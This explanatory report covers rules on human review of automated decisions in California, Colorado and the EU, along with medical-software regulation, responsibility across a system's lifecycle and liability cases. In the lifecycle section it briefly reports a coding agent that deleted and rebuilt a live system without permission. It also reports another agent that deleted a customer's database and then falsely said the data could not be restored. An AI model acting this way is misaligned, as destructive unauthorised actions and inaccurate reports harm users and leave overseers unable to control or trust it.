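An employee who just clicks "confirm" fails this test, so the regulations still apply to the tool. But if the reviewer passes, they do not apply at all, however much the tool's score influenced her decision. The test also sets no minimum review time per case and does not depend on how often she disagrees with the tool.

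California considered a broader rule in a November 2024 draft, which also covered software whose output was a key factor in a human decision. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* recounts objections that the draft could apply to spreadsheets, calculators and tools that merely assist people. Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, and the final version dropped that category of software.

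If the regulations do apply, the business must tell people about the tool before using it and, if asked, explain how the tool processed their data and what it produced. The business must also let them either opt out or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. There is an exception for tools used only to assess how well an applicant would do a job, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. Most small businesses are exempt because the regulations cover only companies with annual revenue of about $28 million or more, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or a business built mainly on selling or sharing personal data.

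The main weakness is that each business decides for itself whether its reviewers pass the test. If it decides they do, it sends no notice, so a rejected applicant may never learn there was a tool to ask about.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new act, SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The act covers roughly the same areas as California's regulations, plus insurance and essential government services. It has no size threshold and also applies to non-profits.

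Colorado's act covers a tool's output only if it materially influences a decision, meaning that it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the act excludes tools that only summarise information for a reviewer without producing a score, ranking or prediction that influences the outcome. This exclusion could become a significant gap, because a chatbot's summary can make an applicant sound weak without giving her a score.

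Proving that advice affected an outcome is hard, as the German claimants found when courts required them to show what role SCHUFA's score had played. Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that put this burden on the deployer. The rules presume that a tool's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process, according to the adopted text quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026).

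The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, including evidence that she independently reviewed substantial information other than the output and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. The deployer can also use evidence that its decision was inconsistent with the output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because he saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of his review. If he instead hires the person at the top of a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer can't rebut the presumption.

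If a tool materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to tell the candidate what role the tool played, and 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. The employer has to provide this review only to the extent that doing so is commercially reasonable. Candidates can also have false facts corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores.

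People who receive these notices may still learn little about how independent the reviewers were. The August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), included a sample notice to a software developer whose employer had refused her a promotion. The notice listed her performance and technical assessment scores as the main reasons and included a statement that two people had reviewed the decision, but no information on whether they had ever rejected a recommendation.

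### One vacancy under both sets of rules

The recruiter in the earlier example receives a ranked list of 300 applicants, reads the top ten applications, interviews four people and hires the one ranked seventh. Suppose her employer is large enough for California's regulations to apply.

| Rejected applicants | Do California's regulations apply? | Does Colorado's act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 290 whose applications nobody read | Yes, because nobody considered any other information about them | Yes, because the ranking determined the outcome |
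| 6 whose applications she read but whom she did not interview | No, if her review passes the three-part test | Yes, unless the employer can show that she reviewed them properly and had time to do so |
| 3 whom she interviewed | Probably not | Presumed so, but the employer can probably rebut this |

In California, the employer might argue that the recruiter reviewed the ranking as a whole and chose where to stop reading. The argument is weak because the test requires her to consider other relevant information, and she had none about the 290 applicants. Even if it fails, those applicants may get only a notice and access to information, since the exception for hiring tools can remove their right to opt out or appeal.

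In Colorado, the 290 people can ask for a human review. If 29 of them do and each review takes half an hour, the employer needs 14.5 hours. But an employer that sends its disclosure on day 30 and gets a request the same day can finish the review on day 75, when someone else may already have started the job.

The two states differ most over the nine applicants whose applications the recruiter read. In California, the employer can reasonably conclude that the regulations don't apply and tell these applicants nothing. A California regulator who disagrees would have to show that the recruiter's review was inadequate, whereas in Colorado the employer needs evidence that the review was adequate. If the recruiter had simply hired the top-ranked applicant without reading anything, the rules of both states would have applied.

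### Would the presumption change how people decide?

Evidence of adequate time is more likely than the other evidence Colorado accepts to change how an employer works, because providing that time costs money. Staney, who writes a newsletter on recruitment, points out that employers bought these tools to get through applications faster, but speed can now count against them. He can't remember anyone in his 20 years in the industry asking a recruiter to show how she reached a decision.

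An employer can more easily manufacture evidence that its decisions differ from the tool's advice. The second office in the earlier table could show a regulator 20 overrides as evidence of independence, even though they were no better than random. An override is relevant if it concerns the applicant who complained, but it is much weaker evidence about the treatment of other applicants.

A genuine review also doesn't prove that the score had no influence, since advice can sway even people who have already formed an opinion, as in the CORA study. A recruiter who sees a low score first may read an application carefully but still judge it more harshly. Colorado's evidence can show that the recruiter could have reached a different result, but not what she would have decided without the score.

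An employer could avoid the presumption by hiding scores until the recruiter has made a final decision. But she would then have to read all 300 applications, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each, so the tool would save her no time. The employer could still use the scores afterwards to look for strong applicants she had missed, but if it reopened those cases, the scores would influence the decisions.

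### Enforcement and objections

In early December 2026, Colorado's rules were adopted but not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the penalties at up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any correctable violation. A company without evidence of proper review may escape a penalty by improving its process after he contacts it. The act also requires companies to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance, and it sets separate duties for developers.

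A lawsuit has also put enforcement on hold. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law. Under a court order, the state can't enforce the law until two weeks after the judge rules. The order doesn't change the act's start date of 1 January, so deployers can't assume they will never have to comply.

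Business groups objected to both the timing and the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the start of companies' obligations. He pointed out that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" isn't binding. He also wanted a narrower presumption that matched the statute. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups also raised possible conflicts with existing laws at the hearing on 26 October.

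Crenshaw has a point about the presumption. The statute requires an output to affect the outcome, but the rules presume that it did merely because someone looked at it. Without the presumption, however, the attorney general would have to prove what happened in a recruiter's mind, and the employer has most of the relevant records. Crenshaw's complaint about timing is also reasonable, because companies will have had only weeks to study the adopted text before 1 January. The pause in enforcement makes this less urgent, though companies can't plan around a court ruling whose date they don't know.

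The privacy group EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, made a more specific proposal in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill argued that people need to know the grounds for a decision to challenge it effectively, and wanted records of what human reviewers had considered. Such records would also help the attorney general tell whether a reviewer had examined a decision or merely signed it.

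### Discipline and dismissal in California

California's privacy regulations give little protection to a worker whose manager meets the three-part test and then follows a tool's advice to dismiss him. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 947, a separate law on the use of automated systems in discipline and dismissal.

SB 947 follows a broader California bill, SB 7, which Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025. SB 7 would have prohibited employers from disciplining or dismissing a worker solely because of an automated output. Employers that relied "primarily" on the output would have needed a human reviewer to gather and consider other relevant information, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. SB 947 keeps the requirement that a person check the software's output before the employer acts on it against a worker.

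How much this achieves depends on what the check involves. In an example from the Dutch guidance, a warehouse worker clocked in late after a dentist's appointment. His manager could sign the dismissal without asking him anything and still say that the decision was not based solely on software. A manager who has to look at the worker's leave requests and hear his explanation will probably find out about the appointment, which is information the software lacked.

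Employers could still reduce this check to paperwork by attaching the same three documents to every dismissal. The word "primarily" in SB 7 would have created another loophole, because an employer could have avoided gathering anything by claiming that it gave the software slightly less weight. To test whether managers are really reviewing cases, an inspector could look at how often they drop one after hearing from the worker. If they never do, they may be ignoring what workers say, though the software could also be extremely accurate.

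### Insurance denials

Several states require a clinician to make the decision when a health insurer denies treatment as medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use software to assess requests, but only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny them on these grounds. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making these denials, even in part. Colorado has a separate law on AI in coverage decisions, HB 26-1139, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

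A clinician's signature alone does not show that anyone reviewed the case. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged claims where the patient's diagnosis was not one Cigna accepted for the test, and doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Cigna said the process was meant to speed up payment for common, inexpensive tests and took place after patients had received care.

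Those refusals could comply with a law that only required a doctor to make the final decision, because a doctor signed each one. Arizona's duty to review each denial individually would be much harder to satisfy in 1.2 seconds. Someone still has to check compliance, and the simplest way is to require insurers to report to regulators the time spent on each denial and the share of proposed denials that doctors reject.

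These laws concentrate human effort on refusals, where patients have most to lose, because software can still approve treatment without a clinician. But a clinician who sees only cases the software has proposed to refuse may come to expect refusals. The Dutch suggestion of adding randomly chosen cases would help here too, as long as she doesn't know which cases were added.

State insurance laws also have limited reach. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating the private Medicare plans involved in the nH Predict dispute and health plans that employers fund themselves. Patients in those plans have to rely on federal rules.

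### The FDA's test for medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, applies a test that depends on what a clinician can check. Under a 2016 federal statute, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so its developer does not need the FDA's approval to sell it. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic devices or similar patterns.
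- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them.

The software that marks growths during a colonoscopy fails the first condition, so it counts as a device even if its developers explain clearly how it works. The last condition may determine whether software that suggests a drug based on a patient's records is a device. The FDA's guidance recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to develop it and how well it performed in tests. It also recommends that the software point out missing information about the patient. The FDA is wary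 of software for urgent decisions, since a clinician may have no time to review the recommendations.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed one requirement in this guidance. Previously, software generally had to offer a clinician several options to avoid being treated as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A list may not protect patients much better than a single recommendation, even though a single recommendation looks more like a default, because the American radiologists mentioned earlier usually chose the top diagnosis on their list.

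The test changes how developers design software, because explaining the advice can spare them the cost and delay of FDA review. But passing depends only on whether a clinician could review the basis for a recommendation, not on whether she does or whether the review helps her. A hospital can buy software that passes and then give its doctors too little time to read the explanations.

Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive, as citations did in the CORA study. Developers could therefore satisfy the last condition with an explanation that makes doctors more likely to follow bad advice. The FDA could guard against this by requiring developers to plant errors in the advice and show that the explanation helps doctors reject them.

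## Who should be responsible at each stage of a system's life?

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors two minutes to check each recommendation from its software, and one doctor follows wrong advice because the software's explanation sounded convincing. The doctor made the decision and is the easiest to blame because her signature is on the file, but the developer designed the explanation and the hospital set the schedule.

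### Many hands and one signature

So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for the result. In 1980 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Blaming the person at the top can be unfair, because they may have known nothing about the decision, while blaming the whole organisation lets everyone in it escape blame. Thompson proposed judging each person separately, by asking whether something they did or failed to do helped cause the result, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

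In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for a machine only if they could know and control how it would behave. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its developer can't predict what it will do and its operator can't fully control it, so it may be unfair to blame either of them. Nobody deserves blame in a responsibility gap, unlike the problem of many hands, where several people may deserve it and the difficulty is dividing it among them.

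People usually find someone to blame anyway. The anthropologist M. C. Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system she barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation.

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) apply Elish's idea to an incident at Amazon in December 2025. Kiro, the company's coding agent, was supposed to fix a fault in a service that tracks cloud costs. Instead it deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking anyone, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. But nobody had extended Amazon's rule requiring two people's approval to AI agents. It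 would be unfair to blame them for that omission unless extending the rule was the engineer's job.

Medsker and Virmani argue that calling a system "autonomous" hides the people who chose its training objectives, its permissions and where to use it. On this view, an apparent responsibility gap is often just a failure to give someone a duty beforehand. Their argument is convincing for most systems that advise on decisions about people. The Polish profiling formula did not learn anything, and the ministry had chosen its 20-60-20 target. The developer of a language model can't predict which applicants the model will get wrong, but can measure how many, and someone at the deployer decides whether that number is acceptable.

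But assigning duties does not remove the gap entirely. If a system is right in 95% of cases and everyone involved does their job well, some people will still get a wrong decision that is nobody's fault. Someone should have to justify accepting that error rate, and the people affected still need a correction and perhaps compensation.

### An owner for each stage

Lifecycle responsibility means giving someone a named duty at every stage, from choosing a system's purpose to retiring it. The table below combines several laws and proposals, none of which contains all of it.

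| Stage | Accountable role | Decision it owns | Record it leaves | Trigger for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Head of the deployer | Whether to use software for this decision, and how | Written justification, including uses ruled out | Staff start using it for something else |
| Data | Developer's data lead | Which records to train on and which facts to use | Sources, known gaps, groups with few records | An important group is missing or mislabelled |
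| Validation | Developer's test lead | Whether the system is accurate enough for its stated uses | Error rates for each group and each setting tested | Errors exceed a limit fixed before testing |
| Purchase | Deployer's purchasing manager | Whether to buy, and on what terms | Contract, and a test on the deployer's own past cases | The developer won't supply the evidence the deployer needs |
| Thresholds and defaults | Deployer's service manager | Cut-off scores, what the screen shows first, what happens if nobody acts | Dated log of every setting, with reasons | A setting is outside the range tested |
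| Daily use | Reviewer for the case, team manager for her workload | Whether to follow the advice, and how much time she gets | Evidence read, reason, time spent | She lacks the time or facts to disagree |
| Monitoring | Deployer's quality officer, outside the reviewers' team | Whether the system stays in use | Override, error-catch and reversal rates | The error-catch rate falls below an agreed minimum, or one error keeps recurring |
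| Updates | Developer's release manager | What to change, and when | Version number, list of changes, direct notice to deployers | Results on a fixed set of test cases change unexpectedly |
| Retirement | Head of the deployer | When to withdraw the system and what replaces it | Archived versions and logs, list of open cases | Support ends, or a serious fault outlasts its repair deadline |

The rows on purpose, validation and monitoring are based on Green's proposal that agencies justify an algorithm, test it and monitor it after adoption. The measures under monitoring come partly from the EDPS checklist. The rows on data and updates follow the EU's AI Act and Colorado's act. The row on daily use combines the Dutch guidance on reviewers' working conditions with Lumbroso's argument for recording reasons. The rows on purchase, thresholds and retirement, and most of the stopping triggers, are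 inferences from the failures described in earlier sections and have less support in existing rules.

The reviewer appears in only one row, where her manager is responsible for her workload. If she lacks the time or facts to disagree, she can return the case undecided instead of signing it. Every owner needs a similar power to stop the process. A quality officer who can only write a memo when the error-catch rate falls may become another moral crumple zone, because people can later ask her why she did not stop the system.

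A small council could not afford a separate person for each row, and doesn't need one. One manager could handle both the purchase and the thresholds, for example. But whoever monitors the results should not also set the thresholds, because they would be checking their own work.

When duties are divided by stage, people can also miss problems that arise between stages. Medsker and Virmani cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that disasters in complex, tightly connected systems come from interactions between parts. This is a reason to make the head of the deploying organization answerable for how the stages fit together, as well as for the system's purpose.

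### How the AI Act divides duties

The AI Act places most of the duties for a high-risk system on its developer. These duties include managing risks, checking the quality of the training data, testing accuracy, writing documentation and instructions, and designing the system for human oversight under Article 14.

Under Article 25, a company legally becomes the developer and takes over these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore take on all of a developer's duties, perhaps without realising it.

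The original developer then no longer counts as the developer of that system, but it must cooperate with the new developer and provide the necessary information and technical access. This duty does not apply if the original developer clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A chatbot company could therefore add a sentence to its terms and leave the employer with duties that the employer lacks the evidence to fulfil. But it would be harsh to make the company support a use it had expressly ruled out.

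Under Article 26, deployers must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think using it as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities.

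Neither article expressly requires anyone to justify the cut-off score, although it can determine who gets refused. If the instructions allow any cut-off between 20 and 60, a deployer can pick 60 to clear a backlog and still comply with them.

These duties do not apply yet. The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act is already in force, unlike the proposed changes to data protection law. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

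### Colorado's duties for developers

Colorado's act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, mainly requires developers to give deployers information. A developer must disclose any harmful uses it knows of, what the tool is for, what categories of data it was trained on, and when deployers should not use it. The developer must also give instructions for monitoring the tool and for human review.

A developer must notify deployers, within a reasonable time, of any update likely to affect the tool's results in its intended use. The act expressly includes changes to default settings, which can change many decisions without anyone at the deployer making a choice. Public release notes are enough only if the developer also notifies each deployer directly. Developers must keep version numbers and lists of changes for at least three years.

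As in the EU, a company can become a developer by changing someone else's product. If it deliberately adapts a tool so that the tool now materially influences decisions covered by the act, it takes on a developer's duties. The original developer no longer has those duties if an unrelated company changes what the tool is meant to do.

Many companies also sell products built on another company's language model. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules call such a company a "midstream developer" if both the model and its own product fall under the act. The company would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the model's documentation and pass it on to its customers. Without that documentation, a landlord using a tenant-screening product might get a manual from the seller but learn nothing about the limits of the model inside it.

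Responsibility can also pass from one deployer to another. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's adopted rules expressly count servicing and collection as financial services. A firm that takes over a loan and uses software to decide how to treat the borrower may therefore have its own duties, even though another company approved the loan.

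The main weakness is that the act does not make developers look for problems. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the act omits the mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care in the 2024 law it replaced. Developers have to disclose the limitations they know about, so one that runs fewer tests has less to disclose. The act leaves the work in the table's validation row largely to the market, although it is cheaper to follow than the earlier law, and impact assessments can become empty paperwork.

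The act also leaves a gap for tools that organisations build themselves. A bank that develops a scoring tool only for its own use does not count as a developer. It still has a deployer's duties to notify applicants and keep records, but nobody has a developer's duty to write down the tool's known limitations for the bank's staff.

### When the deployer lacks the evidence

In both the EU and Colorado, the deployer usually has to explain a decision to the person affected, but it may not have the evidence to do so. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the deployer, its software supplier, the cloud provider and the company behind the model may each hold part of that evidence. Organisations often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, prompt, settings, thresholds or retrieved documents that shaped the result. Suppliers also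 replace models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

In the invented notice about a refused loan, the bank told the applicant that she would have scored 53 points without the missed payment. To work that out, it had to run the same version of the program again with one fact changed. If the supplier had since replaced that version and kept no copy, the bank could not have given her this explanation or checked whether the original score was right.

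Colorado's act partly excuses deployers in this position. If a rejected applicant asks for details such as the tool's version number or the sources of her data, the deployer has to provide only what the developer supplied. This is fair to a small landlord who can't force a software company to answer, but it also means a deployer with poor documentation owes applicants less. Under the August draft, developers may withhold only trade secrets and legally protected information. They must state the legal basis for withholding it and still explain enough in a form that doesn't reveal the secret.

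Deployers may also delete records before anyone asks for them. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. If an applicant learns about the software after eight months, the deployer may already have lawfully deleted the log. Colorado's three-year minimum is longer, but its act does not always require a deployer's records to include version numbers or lists of changes.

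A deployer can close much of the gap in its contract. It can require the supplier to:

- attach the version number, settings and facts used to every recommendation
- announce updates early enough for the deployer to test them
- keep old versions for as long as people can challenge decisions
- provide the same access after the contract ends

The AI Act requires a similar written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. Article 25 does not require one between the developer and the deployer, so the deployer has to negotiate one. A large developer may refuse to change its standard terms for one small council, though it might consider it for 50 councils that buy together.

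The log also has to date from the time of the decision because, as Medsker and Virmani warn, a system's later explanation may be false. In 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's database during a trial, then wrongly reported that he could not restore the earlier version. He recovered the data himself. If a language model recommended a refusal three months ago, the bank should therefore not treat an explanation the model generates now as evidence of the reason.

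Detailed logs also create a privacy risk for applicants, because they may contain payslips, medical letters and other private documents. The deployer can reduce this risk by restricting access and deleting the logs once the time for challenges has passed. Even a complete log of what the software did can't show whether the reviewer thought about its advice, so the table has a separate record for daily use.

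### A refused heating subsidy

In an invented case set in early 2027, a Colorado county uses software to help decide who gets a heating subsidy. Applicants qualify if their income averaged no more than $2,600 a month over the previous three months. The software scores each application from 0 to 100. The developer tested a setup in which the software recommends refusing applications that score below 20 and approving those that score 80 or more, and a caseworker fully assesses the rest.

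Rosa, a care worker, earns $1,100 every two weeks. She had two paydays in November, two in December and three in January, so her average was

7 × $1,100 / 3 ≈ $2,567 a month,

and she qualified. But the software gave her 31 points and recommended refusal. A caseworker accepted the recommendation, and the county turned her down.

Two changes in January had led to this. The developer updated the software so that, by default, it used only the latest month's income, which was $3,300 for Rosa. The developer mentioned the change in its public release notes but did not notify the county. A week later, the county's service manager raised the cut-off for refusal from 20 to 40 to reduce a backlog.

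Without the update, Rosa would have scored 85 and the software would have recommended approval. Without the new cut-off, her 31 points would have led to a full assessment, in which a caseworker would have added up her payslips. The refusal required both changes, so the developer and the county can each blame the other.

The table makes it easier to say who failed:

| Stage | What happened | Who failed |
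|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The county's director had justified using the software in writing | Nobody |
| Data | The training records included many people paid every two weeks | Nobody |
| Validation | The developer had properly tested the original version | Nobody |
| Purchase | The contract let the developer change defaults without the county's agreement | Purchasing manager |
| Thresholds and defaults | Nobody had tested a refusal cut-off of 40 | Service manager |
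| Daily use | The caseworker had eight minutes for the file and did not open the payslips | Mainly her team manager, who set the quota |
| Monitoring | Refusals rose from 10% to 24% of applications, but the quality officer checked the figures only every three months | Quality officer |
| Updates | The developer did not rerun its test cases or notify the county directly | Release manager |
| Retirement | The county had kept its old worksheet and could switch the software off at once | Nobody |

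The caseworker bears some of the blame, because the payslips were in Rosa's file. But on Thompson's two questions she is less to blame than some of the others, although hers is the only one of their names in the file. Her omission helped cause the refusal, but she did not know about either change and her quota left her little time to find out. The release manager knew exactly what had changed, and the service manager chose the cut-off and could have asked for a test first.

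Colorado's August draft would require the county to tell Rosa her score and the main reason for the refusal. She would learn that the software had used an income of $3,300. The mistake was in using January's income, but she did earn that much that month, so her right to correct false data would not help.

She would need a human review instead. The act defines this as a review by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations and the main factors behind it. A reviewer who added up Rosa's seven payslips would reverse the refusal.

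But the review would correct only Rosa's case. Suppose the county has refused 400 applications since the update. If its log includes the software version and the income figure behind each recommendation, a clerk can search for people whose January income was over the limit but whose three-month average was not, and reopen perhaps 46 cases. If the log includes only the applications and scores, the reviewer may blame Rosa's refusal on a careless caseworker and investigate no further. Even if she suspects a wider fault, the county would have to reassess all 400 applications. At an hour each, that would take one caseworker ten weeks in the middle of winter.

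## Who pays when followed advice causes harm?

A review could still get Rosa her heating subsidy, but it can't undo an injury. If a doctor follows wrong advice from an AI or rejects correct advice, and a patient is harmed, the patient may sue. If courts treat one of these mistakes more harshly than the other, the doctor has a reason to risk the one they treat less harshly.

### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

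Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality, which in one case was bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI.

| What participants read about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
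|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed, but the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |

Suppose a patient's injury is worth $1 million, and a radiologist has about a 75% chance of losing in court if she rejects a correct warning and a 50% chance if she accepts a wrong all-clear. Her expected bill is about $750,000 in the first case and $500,000 in the second. If she acts on a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary scan but probably won't sue. Insurance normally pays such bills, but a lawsuit still takes up her time and hurts her reputation, so following the warning is safer for her. McLaughlin and Spiess's main model includes this kind of penalty.

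Other experiments held the treatment constant. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries weigh testimony from experts hired by each side.

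The patient had ovarian cancer, and the AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | American public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
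| Unusual | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The American public rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when her dose matched the AI's advice, whichever dose she gave. The German physicians rated her 0.76 points higher for a match if she gave the unusual dose, but a match made no significant difference if she gave the standard one. All groups gave their lowest ratings to a doctor who gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice, although even her average rating was above the midpoint of 4.

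However, when the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting its advice about equally reasonable, so a doctor would have little legal reason to follow it. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with the software but soon became comfortable overriding it. Neither the interviews nor the experiments show what a court would do. The interviews covered what radiologists feared, and participants in the experiments read a short case and gave individual opinions, whereas a real jury hears witnesses and deliberates.

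### Negligence

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her injury. The hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, and it may also be negligent itself, for instance if it allows doctors only two minutes to check each AI recommendation. But the patient may know the doctor's name without knowing about the time limit. This is one way a doctor becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

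Negligence law is less useful to someone wrongly refused a loan or a job, because courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

An injured person can claim compensation from a product's manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly extends this rule to software placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Governments must write it into national law by the same date. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's government had not yet introduced a bill in parliament on 4 December.

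The patient must still prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Software is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. One wrong recommendation may not prove a defect, since no diagnostic tool is always right. But courts must consider how people can be expected to use a product, so a patient could argue that the developer should have foreseen that hurried doctors would trust a convincing explanation.

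The directive makes proof easier for the patient. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer fails to do so, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the developer then has to disprove it. A court also presumes a defect if the software doesn't meet safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could count as such rules once they apply.

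The developer can't reduce the compensation it owes the patient by pointing out that the doctor also made a mistake. The doctor's signature therefore protects the developer much less than it would if courts divided the compensation between them. A hospital that builds software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

The directive's main limit is that it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive does not cover money lost through an AI agent's mistakes. It would not help a rejected loan applicant either, unless the refusal harmed her health. The people who won damages from SCHUFA in German regional courts relied on data protection law, which the directive leaves in place.

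The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook, but the Act gives injured people no right to compensation.

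Bringing back the old text would do little for people harmed by AI advice. Its preamble excluded cases in which AI only advised a person who then acted, on the grounds that the harm could be traced to that person. This reasoning makes sense if she actually made the decision, but not if she had two minutes to decide and a quota to meet.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, discrimination law may allow a rejected applicant to sue the software supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all rejected him. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that the rejections often came within minutes, frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers.

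Mobley claims "disparate impact", meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, so he does not have to show that Workday meant to discriminate. Workday argued that employment law did not apply to it because it was not his prospective employer, but the federal laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 the court let the case continue because, according to the law firm Akin Gump, Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) adds that the court wanted to avoid loopholes in liability.

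In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim over age discrimination. Workday has since argued that federal age law gives job applicants no right to bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have interpreted the law that way. In June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, largely rejected Workday's latest attempt to have the claims dismissed. The claims under California law survived because Workday is headquartered in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The courts have yet to decide whether a supplier is liable, as Fellows (2026) points out in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*.

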